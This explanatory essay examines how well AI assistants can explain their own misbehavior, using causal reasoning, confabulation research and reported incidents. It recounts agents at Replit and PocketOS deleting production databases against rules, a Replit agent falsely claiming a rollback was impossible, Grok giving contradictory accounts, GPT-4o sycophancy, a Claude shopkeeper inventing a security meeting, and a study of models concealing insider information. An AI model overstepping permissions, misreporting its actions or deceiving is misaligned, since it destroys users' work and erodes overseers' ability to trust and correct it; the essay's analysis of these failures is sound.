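# Should AI assistants explain the causes of their own past misbehavior?

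## What an assistant can and cannot see when asked why it misbehaved

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes invent facts, delete files or break rules that their makers set. Users and reporters then often ask the assistant why it did so, and it usually gives a fluent explanation in the first person. Whether assistants should explain themselves in this way depends a good deal on how much information they have about the causes of their behavior.

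In an invented case, a clothing shop runs a customer-service assistant on its website. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but all day one Tuesday the assistant quotes 90. On Wednesday, a customer whose return the shop has refused goes back to the chat and asks why. The assistant replies, "I told you that you had 90 days, which was wrong. I relied on an outdated version of our policy. I should have checked the current one, as my instructions require. I'm sorry, and it won't happen again."

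This assistant is built on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly calculating probabilities for the next word and picking one partly at random. What it writes depends mainly on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set by training. They stay the same from one conversation to the next until a developer changes them, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training after the initial training. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. It includes the conversation so far and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the shop writes and customers usually never see. It may also include documents, here the shop's policy pages, that software fetches and adds in a process called retrieval.

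The deployed assistant is the model plus its instructions, tools and data sources. An incident is any case where a deployed assistant did something its users or makers regard as wrong, such as Tuesday's error. The incident record is the evidence of what happened, which consists of the conversation text, tool calls, logs, and the history of versions and settings. The shop and the model's developer hold most of that record, and little of it enters the model's context.

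### Five statements in one reply

The assistant's reply contains a report, a causal claim, an admission, an apology and a promise, and no single piece of evidence would support them all.

"I told you that you had 90 days" is a report of what happened, and Tuesday's conversation is enough to confirm it. Confirming a broader report, such as "every customer got the same answer", requires the shop's logs, because one customer's conversation contains nothing about the others.

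When the assistant attributes its misbehavior to the outdated policy, it makes a causal claim, which implies that it would have behaved differently if the policy had been different. The claim may well be true, but establishing it requires knowing what the assistant would have written under different conditions, and a transcript contains only what it did write.

To admit that it broke a rule, an assistant only has to compare what it did with the rule as it stood at the time. It doesn't need to know why it acted that way, just as police can establish speeding from the speed limit and a radar reading without knowing the driver's reasons. The admission can still be false if, for example, an employee mistakenly typed 90 instead of 30 in the system prompt. The assistant then followed its instructions and admitted to a breach that never happened.

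A full apology requires more than an explanation. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology, which include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, and having the standing to take the blame. In one of the paper's examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry but asked in the same reply what the topic had been, so it had no facts to acknowledge. It is also doubtful that a chatbot has the standing to take the blame. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares, the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Magnus and colleagues allow that an apology from a better system could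 be informative, for instance if it grew stronger with the gravity of the mistake and if the system declined to apologize when it had made none.

When an assistant promises "It won't happen again", the evidence would be that somebody has changed the prompt, the document index or the weights, and that tests show the error is gone. Talking to the assistant does none of this. Unless the product has a memory feature, the next customer's conversation starts from the same weights and prompt, with no record of this one.

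### What would make the causal claim true

Of the five claims, the causal one is what people want when they ask "why", and it has a fairly exact meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the common-sense idea that if C is a cause of E, then changing C in the right way changes E. The right way is an intervention, a "surgical" change to C that can affect E only through C. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one, because air pressure drives both. A causal claim therefore describes what happens when someone sets a factor, which can differ from what they would see by only observing it.

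In the refund case, let X be 1 if the system prompt contains the line "90 days" and 0 if it has the correct "30 days", and let Y be 1 if the assistant quotes 90 days to a customer. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = 1) means that someone has set X to 1. The causal effect of the line is then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)),

with the weights, the retrieved pages and the customer's question all as they were on Tuesday. Because the model picks its words partly at random, a single rerun proves little. Suppose that 100 reruns with the wrong line produce 95 wrong answers and 100 reruns with the correct line produce 3. The effect is 0.92, and the line was the cause of most of the errors. Suppose instead that both sets produce 95. Then the line was in plain view and made no difference, perhaps because an old policy page in the retrieved text was enough by itself,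 and the tester has to change the two separately and then together to find out.

Timing is a poor substitute for such a test. If the shop edited its prompt and rebuilt its document index on the same Monday night, errors that began on Tuesday could have come from either change. Undoing both would end the errors without showing which one caused them. To test whether the prompt was responsible, the tester has to restore the old prompt and keep the new index.

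Engineers do run tests of this sort. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes how the company removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt to measure the effect of each. It traced a 3% drop on one evaluation to a new instruction to keep answers short, which it then withdrew. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for systems in which several models work together, similarly takes a hypothesis about where a run failed, alters the instructions at that point, and checks whether the outcome changes. An assistant replying to a customer normally has only a single run behind it and no such comparison, so it has to base its reply on something else.

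### What the reply can draw on instead

The assistant's richest source of evidence is the present context. If the retrieved page above Tuesday's answer gives 90 days and the answer cites that page, the outdated policy is a good hypothesis, and anyone reading the same text would form it. Often, though, the context leaves out part of what was there when the assistant answered. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and according to the developer documentation for Claude, Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the context on recent larger models and removes it on older ones. The assistant also can't be sure from the context that it wrote the earlier turns attributed to it, since according to the same documentation, developers can insert turns that Claude didn't write.

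Diagnosing a failure is hard even with a complete transcript. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models the transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest step whose error ruined the result. On transcripts averaging 9 steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, picked the right step 52% of the time. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, at 39%. The mistake was always somewhere in the transcript in these tests, but the shop's assistant can't assume that its own mistake will be.

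*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why nobody should assume that a model has direct access to the causes of its earlier answer. The model produces its explanation in a separate computation, run on the answer it already gave, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever caused the answer. The model may reconstruct a plausible story from the answer alone. This is one way it can confabulate, which means giving a sincere-sounding explanation without access to the real cause and without intent to deceive.

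A model's weights hold tendencies as well as facts. If fine-tuning on old customer emails has made "90 days" the likely continuation of any sentence about returns, the model can act on that tendency but has no record of when or where it came from. Early tests of how well models can describe such tendencies show modest results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), twelve models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pushback. Their predictions correlated with their measured behavior at only 0.04 when they were given a description of the situation. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, and was similar, at 0.28, when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

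That last number suggests another source, general knowledge of how such systems fail. Training text contains many examples of outdated documents, misread instructions and invented facts, and a model can offer any of these to explain a wrong refund rule. This knowledge provides a useful list of possible causes but can't identify the actual one, because the list would be the same whatever caused the error on Tuesday.

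An assistant with a search tool can also retrieve reports about itself, such as a notice on the shop's status page, a news story, or an engineer's account. These can explain what caused the misbehavior, provided that somebody has investigated and published the findings, and that the report concerns the right version of the product. The second condition is easy to miss. Anthropic posts the system prompts of its Claude apps online, but its *System prompts* explains that the published version is used in some chats with web search off, and that chats with web search on run under other, unpublished versions. A Claude that looks up its own prompt on the web will therefore find one that it is not running under.

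### When the question comes

The customer in the example returned to the same conversation, which is the best case because Tuesday's answer is still in the context and the assistant can quote it. But the assistant may not see the system prompt it had on Tuesday. The model usually keeps nothing between requests, so the shop's software resends the whole history each time, along with the current system prompt. Suppose the shop corrects 90 to 30 in that prompt on Wednesday morning, before the customer writes. The context then contains an instruction to quote 30 days, followed by an answer that quotes 90. If the assistant admitted that it had failed to follow its instructions, the admission would be consistent with everything in its context but wrong.

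Some newer systems can detect a switch like this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes Claude models for which stored reasoning is tied to the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it, so a request can fail with an error if the reasoning belongs to a different conversation. But that error goes to the developer's software and is not included in the text the model uses to write a reply.

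The assistant's context also contains the user's messages, including any accusations. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that each message influences the next and advises against pressing a model until it confesses. A customer who has written three times that the assistant lied has changed the context for its next answer without adding any evidence about what it did.

In a new session the assistant has even less information. It sees only the customer's account of what happened, today's prompt, and whatever retrieval returns today, so it cannot confirm even that it once quoted 90 days. If the shop has since moved to a newer model, the customer is asking "why did you do that?" of a model that had no part in the incident, and any "I" in the answer refers to a different model's conduct.

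### Causes and the traces they leave

How much this matters depends on the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors such as training and system prompts, contextual factors such as tools and retrieved information, and "cognitive errors", meaning observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act. It matches each group with the records an investigator needs, such as change logs for system factors and tool records for contextual ones. The table below shows what evidence the assistant itself would have about five possible causes of the refund error.

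| Cause | In the refund incident | Trace in the same conversation | Trace in a new session | Where better evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | An employee typed 90 for 30 | The present wording, with no sign of an edit; nothing once someone has corrected it | The present wording only | Dated prompt versions, edit log |
| Fine-tune | Training on old emails favored "90 days" | No text; at most a wrong answer with no visible source | No text; the tendency persists if the weights are the same | Training data, change log, old and new weights run side by side |
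| Retrieval change | The index began returning last year's policy page | The old page, if the product keeps retrieved text in the context | Whatever the index returns now | Retrieval log, index history |
| Serving or software fault | A bug cut off the page before the current rule | Sometimes missing or garbled text, often nothing | None | Server logs, deployment history, reruns |
| User manipulation | A customer pasted in a fake policy notice | The customer's message | None, unless a memory feature stored it | Conversation log |

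A cause is hidden if it leaves no identifiable trace in anything the assistant can read when asked. Fine-tuning is usually hidden, and so are most serving faults. A prompt edit becomes hidden as soon as somebody reverses it. Even while the edit stands, the prompt shows only its current wording, not whether anyone changed it, when, or who did, unless the author wrote that in. Deletions are even harder to spot. Simon Willison, a programmer, compared Anthropic's published prompts for Claude 4.6 and 4.7 and found that a passage identifying Donald Trump as the current president had been removed. A model with only the later prompt in its context can't make that comparison.

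User manipulation is the easiest of the five to see, because the manipulating text is normally in the conversation. But it is unlikely to explain a whole day of wrong answers to different customers. Somebody would have had to plant the false rule in a page that retrieval kept fetching, and that page would look to the assistant like any other document.

Faults in the software and hardware that run the model are the hardest for an assistant to see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes bugs that sent requests to the wrong servers, inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Stray Thai characters are visible in a transcript, but the misconfiguration that caused them is not. The word-selection bug depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could succeed and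 then fail a moment later. Users began complaining in early August, and the company's engineers could not at first distinguish the reported problems from ordinary variation.

A model can explain its misbehavior much better when someone gives it the relevant records. In 2026, a bug in Anthropic's coding product kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from the context, so Claude worked with less and less of the text that explained its choices. Anthropic later gave two models the responsible code changes and the surrounding code to see whether either would find the bug. Claude Opus 4.7, which the bug had not affected, found it, but Opus 4.6, one of the two models it had affected, did not.

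## Public incidents: what assistants said and what was found

In several incidents since 2025, an assistant publicly explained its own misbehavior and its company later gave an account of the cause. The company's account is usually better evidence, because its engineers have the logs and can run tests. But the company also has a reputation to protect, and outsiders can rarely check its account. These cases don't show how often assistants' explanations are wrong, because users and journalists mostly share odd or embarrassing answers. Many of the incidents involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on his social network, X.

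### Instructions that Grok could read

In February 2025, a few days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X. MacRumors (2025) reported that some who had turned on its "Think" setting, which displays the model's intermediate reasoning, found an instruction there to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Futurism describes a user who got the same line by demanding that Grok show its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder in charge of engineering, confirmed the line was real and said the company had reversed it.

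Grok's explanation was right in this case because it only had to repeat a sentence from its context. There is also fair evidence that the sentence affected its answers. Grok had been naming Musk as the biggest source of misinformation before users noticed the edit, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), and MacRumors found that Grok seemed to mention Musk and Trump again after the reversal.

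How the line got there is less certain. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Babuschkin as saying that an employee made the change "without asking anyone at the company" and that Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, he added that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, and that code reviewers missed the change. All of these claims come from Babuschkin, and none of this information was in the instruction that Grok could read.

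Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies about baseball, HBO and the Pope. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a May 14 reply to a question about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok wrote, without being asked, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". When Fortune's reporters later asked for an explanation, Grok blamed an "instruction I received from my creators at xAI" and said it "conflicted with my core design" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*).

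xAI gave its account late on Thursday, May 15. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes the statement, which dates an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok had therefore been right that there was an instruction, and right about its subject. It was on weaker ground in attributing the instruction to its "creators". xAI maintained that the change broke company policy and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Grok had no way to tell an approved instruction from an unapproved one.

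Other users got a different explanation. Grok told Mediaite that a "May 2025 fine-tuning update" had given too much weight to the topic's embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text, and described the repair as "rebalancing embeddings and tightening triggers" (Mediaite, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'*, 2025). In another answer, quoted by The Present Age (2025), Grok denied that xAI had instructed it, blamed an "over-weighted subset of training data", and linked to news coverage of the incident.

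If xAI's account is correct, the most technical explanations were wrong. Timing may help explain why the explanations varied. Grok wrote the remark about Kennedy during the incident, when the instruction was presumably still in its context. It gave its explanations to Fortune and Mediaite after the off-topic replies had stopped, and told both that the problem was fixed. By then the instruction was probably no longer in the prompt, so Grok may have based even its correct answer to Fortune on X posts about the incident, including its own.

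Nobody has publicly established who edited the prompt. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had shared a post about murdered white farmers the day before, but conceded that it had no proof. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). Anyone who followed the news could have made the same guess. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that many of the replies were deleted within hours, which left outsiders with an incomplete record of the incident.

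### Causes that Grok could see only in part

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its explanation was that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialled down the woke filters" (Information Age). This was a reasonable hypothesis, because xAI had edited Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, also thought the changes had encouraged the posts (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*). xAI removed the instruction on July 8.

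Later in the week, xAI instead blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, made on July 7 at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. According to its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the update brought a set of old, discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, removing lines to measure their effect as Anthropic did with Claude Code, and singled out three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread instead of refusing.

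Grok's explanation was partly right, since someone had changed its instructions and the change involved political correctness. But "Elon's recent tweaks" suggests the published edit, and nothing in xAI's findings corresponds to a "woke filter". Grok also left out the two lines about tone and engagement, which xAI said caused much of the misbehavior. Musk came closer on July 9, before xAI published its findings, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The old lines were probably in Grok's context while it was posting, since they worked as instructions. But Grok could not have learned which ones mattered by reading them, and xAI had to run experiments to find out.

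The timing supports xAI's account. The published edit had been live since the weekend, and the worst posts came within hours of the upstream update. Still, xAI released no figures from its tests, so outsiders have to trust its summary of them. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* also quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which such tests can't show. Removing lines from a prompt shows that they mattered for this model, but xAI would have had to give the same lines to a different model to find out whether the model mattered too. Critics had reason to ask whether it did, because xAI discloses little about Grok's training data, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes.

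After xAI's statement came out, Grok's explanation changed to match it. Engadget quotes a reply in which Grok blamed outdated code for making it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts" and told the user that the problem was fixed. This was closer to xAI's findings than Grok's earlier explanation of "woke filters", most likely because Grok could now draw on a published investigation. Because xAI had posted its findings from Grok's account, readers could easily mistake the engineers' work for the chatbot's. Willison reproduced the list of faulty lines and credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler".

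On July 13, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, to return only its surname. It answered "Hitler", as TechIssuesToday (2025) reported. In a July 15 statement quoted by Willison, xAI said that Grok has no surname, so it had searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI also said that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok had looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. Outsiders had already seen searches for Musk's posts in Grok's displayed reasoning, which independently supports this second explanation. The surname explanation is xAI's own claim, and The Decoder (2025) reports it as one. xAI changed its prompts so that Grok would stop relying on the web for questions about itself.

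Anyone with the search log could have found this cause quickly, but the one-word answer didn't indicate it. The fault also shows a danger of letting assistants look up their own incidents. What Grok wrote about itself on July 8 became a meme, and a few days later its search returned that meme. A search can return a false explanation in the same way, since web articles also quote Grok's claims about woke filters and embeddings.

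### A suspension that xAI never explained

On August 11, 2025, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. Users then asked Grok why, and Gizmodo (2025) collected three incompatible answers. In one, Grok attributed the suspension to "inappropriate posts" that xAI had since removed. In another, which appeared in screenshots that Gizmodo could not verify, Grok said X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. In the third, Grok denied that it had been suspended and called the story "likely misinformation".

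Grok's answers got more detailed as people kept asking. It told an AFP reporter that a July update had "loosened my filters", making it blunter about Gaza, and that this had set off flags for hate speech. It also accused Musk and xAI of censoring it and "constantly fiddling with my settings". In *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, Al-Sibai found further explanations involving mass reporting by users and a glitch, but could not find the Gaza post that had supposedly led to the suspension. When users showed Grok screenshots of the suspended account, it called them fabricated and argued that if X had suspended it, "I couldn't reply to you!" But a reply would show only that the account was working at that moment, and it could still have been suspended an hour earlier.

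Musk dismissed the suspension as "just a dumb error" and added that Grok didn't know the reason for it. The second remark is very plausible. The platform suspends accounts without involving the model, so nothing in Grok's weights or in an ordinary conversation would record the reason. Grok's contradictions also support Musk on this point, because the account can't have been both suspended and never suspended. But Musk had an interest in dismissing a story in which he was the censor, and he didn't say what the error was. According to AFP, nobody gave an official explanation, and X did not respond to its questions. Grok's denial that it had been suspended was certainly false, but its story about Gaza has been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

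### Causes in training and in the servers

Other faults have causes that an assistant cannot observe. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

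On April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a copy of its announcement in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). By May 2, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI was describing a combination of changes. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, software scores the model's responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

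If a user asked ChatGPT that weekend why it was being so agreeable, the model had no record of any of this to draw on. After Sunday night, the new system prompt may have given it a hint that something was wrong, but that fix did not identify the cause. OpenAI was not certain of the cause either, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and writing that each of the changes "may have played a part". Withdrawing the whole update did not show which change was responsible, and OpenAI published no tests that separated them.

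Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when Claude got worse. The first covers August and September 2025 and describes three faults in the systems that run the models. The second covers March and April 2026 and describes three changes to the coding product Claude Code and related tools.

| Fault or change | Dates | Extent or reason | What a transcript might show |
|---|---|---|---|
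| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 16, 2025, on Anthropic's own service; the fix began to roll out on September 4 | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Poorer answers |
| A misconfiguration corrupted word selection | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Three Claude models on Anthropic's own service | Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
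| A compiler bug could drop the likeliest word | Late August 2025; withdrawn from September 4 | Confirmed only for Claude Haiku 3.5 | Faults that come and go |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | A deliberate change to reduce delays | Shorter reasoning |
| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sessions left idle for more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition |
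| The system prompt asked for shorter text | April 16 to 20, 2026 | A 3% drop on one evaluation | The instruction itself |

Claude could see only the last of these causes, an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. It couldn't tell from reading the instruction that it was new or that it lowered the quality of the code. Anthropic's staff had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline in quality, and found one only when they ran a broader set of evaluations.

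Anthropic's engineers made mistakes in tracing these bugs even with extensive records, and an assistant that names a cause within seconds of a question has done none of that investigation. In December 2024, the engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, they removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. In its 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic also admits that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. In 2026, two unrelated experiments made the deleted-reasoning bug hard to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, according to its April 2026 account.

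Anthropic's accounts are more specific than xAI's or OpenAI's, but they too come from the company whose product failed. Some outside evidence exists for 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing straight away, and that it was reasoning less. InfoQ (2026) judges that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, although that account doesn't confirm everything she claimed. Session files are better evidence of symptoms than of causes. In reply to a detailed analysis of the decline, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that one suspected cause, a setting introduced in February, hid Claude's reasoning from the screen but did not reduce it.

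### Agents questioned in the same session

An agent is an assistant that can act through tools, for example by running commands on a database. If a user questions an agent right after a mistake, the commands it ran and their results are often still in its context, so it has better evidence than Grok usually had. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the agent of Replit, a programming platform. The agent deleted his production database, which held the app's real data, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

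Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," and "I destroyed months of work in seconds." It admitted to running commands without permission. According to Tom's Hardware, when asked, it rated the damage 95 out of 100, and it explained that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Analytics India Magazine, citing Lemkin's screenshots, reported that the panic supposedly began when the agent saw an empty database and assumed that its next command would be safe.

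Some of these statements are easier to check than others. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Comparing the commands with Lemkin's written rule against changes without permission shows the breach. The tool results would show whether a query came back empty. The claim that the agent panicked can't be checked against a log, because panic is an inner state. People often use the word to explain deleting things in a hurry. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* quotes Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin, who says of such answers more generally that what feels like deception is often a model trying to produce a response that "sounds appropriate based on the prompt".

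The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and reported on July 19 that it had worked, in a post preserved by the AI Incident Database. This was the most harmful thing the agent said after the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. It was also easy to check. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature as covering "any database changes", and Masad said Replit had backups. Some reporters still believed the agent. Analytics India Magazine wrote that there was no way to reverse the deletion, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* described Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes".

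In his account of the incident, Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which "should never be possible", and that Replit was starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically. If the agent had been able to reach only a development copy, the same command would have left the real data alone. For the purpose of prevention, then, the missing separation was a cause, whatever led the agent to run the command. The agent had instead talked about panic and broken trust, which concern its own character and are of little use to an engineer.

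A similar deletion followed on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a test environment. It used an access token with very broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. This also erased the production database and its backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Railway later helped recover the data. Headlines focused on the agent's confession, "I violated every principle I was given."

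The agent could have based part of that sentence on the session, where it could compare the deletion request with the rules it had received, which were presumably there too. Confirming "every" would require checking each rule. The session could not show why the agent broke the rules. "I violated" suggests that it had the principles in mind and went against them, but the log would contain the same request if it had mistaken the volume for a test one or failed to connect a general rule with this command. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives a different reason, that the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote instead of "systemic failures" at the companies that supplied his tools. The token's broad permissions are documented, and narrower ones could have prevented the deletion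 under any of these explanations.

An agent can also add a false cause to its own records, which it may later rely on to explain what it did. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. Around April 1, 2025, the model began to claim that it was a person and would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with that team, which never took place, in which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The model gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic could not say why the confusion had started or stopped.

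## Confabulation: explanations given without knowledge of the cause

Claude's story about an April Fool's joke is probably an example of confabulation. Neurologists first used the term for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. An assistant confabulates when it gives an explanation of its own behavior, true or false, as though it knew the cause, but has no information that would identify the cause and does not intend to deceive anyone.

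### True explanations, guesses, errors and lies

Suppose the clothing shop's assistant really did quote 90 days because retrieval had fetched an outdated page, and that the software has since dropped the page from the context. When the customer asks why, the assistant replies, "I relied on an outdated version of our policy." The reply is true, but it may still be a confabulation. To find out, let C be the cause of the wrong answer, and let E be 1 if the assistant blames an outdated page. The test is whether the explanation changes with the cause:

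P(E = 1 | do(C = outdated page)) − P(E = 1 | do(C = typo in the prompt)).

If the shop has also corrected the typo by the time the customer asks, the model has the same weights and receives the same text in both cases. It will therefore blame an outdated page equally often in each, perhaps 80 times in 100, so the difference is zero. The explanation is right in one case and wrong in the other, and it gives no information about which case occurred. If the old page were still in the context, the assistant would probably blame it more often than if it were absent, and would then be inferring the cause from evidence.

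Philosophers call it epistemic luck when someone believes something true for reasons unconnected to its truth. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that people should credit a model with understanding only if its explanation is coherent, matches the real causes, and has "a proper basing relation" to what the model did. The shop assistant's reply is coherent and matches the cause, but it lacks that basing relation.

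A guess becomes a confabulation when the assistant presents it as something it knows. "It may have been an old policy page, but I can't check" is a guess, even if it turns out to be correct.

Confabulation in the narrower sense covers only explanations of one's own behavior, not ordinary factual errors. Journalists sometimes use "confabulated" for anything a model invents, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) does for made-up quotations in a book. People can also be wrong about a cause without confabulating. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers wrongly believed they had fixed the fault behind the dropped words, but they had investigated it.

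An assistant lies only if it knows its explanation is false. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. An assistant that could see the typo and blamed an old page to protect the shop would meet this definition. The reply alone can't show whether the assistant had that intent, but experiments can provide some evidence. Shkolnikov had two models play a trader who had used inside information, and asked whether they had received any. One model's preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know than when the manager did, and the other's was 13 points higher. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, but the result means researchers can't assume a model's false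 explanations are innocent.

### How people explain choices they didn't make

To show that people confabulate, psychologists have influenced a person's choice and then asked the person to explain it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described several such studies in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, chose the best, and explained their choice. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Yet nobody mentioned position, and people instead cited differences between the stockings that did not exist.

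Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation draw on common ideas about why anyone would do such a thing. Better knitting is a believable reason to choose a pair of stockings, but their position on the right is not. On this account, people's explanations are often correct because the believable reason is often the real one, but an observer with the same ideas would be correct about as often.

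Split-brain patients provide an even clearer case. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a patient who looked at two pictures at once. A picture of a chicken claw went to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene went to his right. Asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The experimenters knew that he had chosen the shovel because of the snow scene, which his left hemisphere had not seen. However, few people have had this operation, and the finding comes from brains with an unusual injury.

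In a 2005 experiment published in *Science*, Petter Johansson and colleagues found something similar in people without any injury. Participants looked at pairs of face photographs and picked the more attractive face in each. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Many justified the choice they had not made, sometimes by praising features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

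Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared answers written by AI. Each person made 20 comparisons, and after four of them the next page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. Some who didn't object gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so people who don't report a swap haven't always lost track of what they chose. Others gave reasons that fitted only the substitute. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substitute for its claim about the object's brightness.

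### Why models need their own evidence

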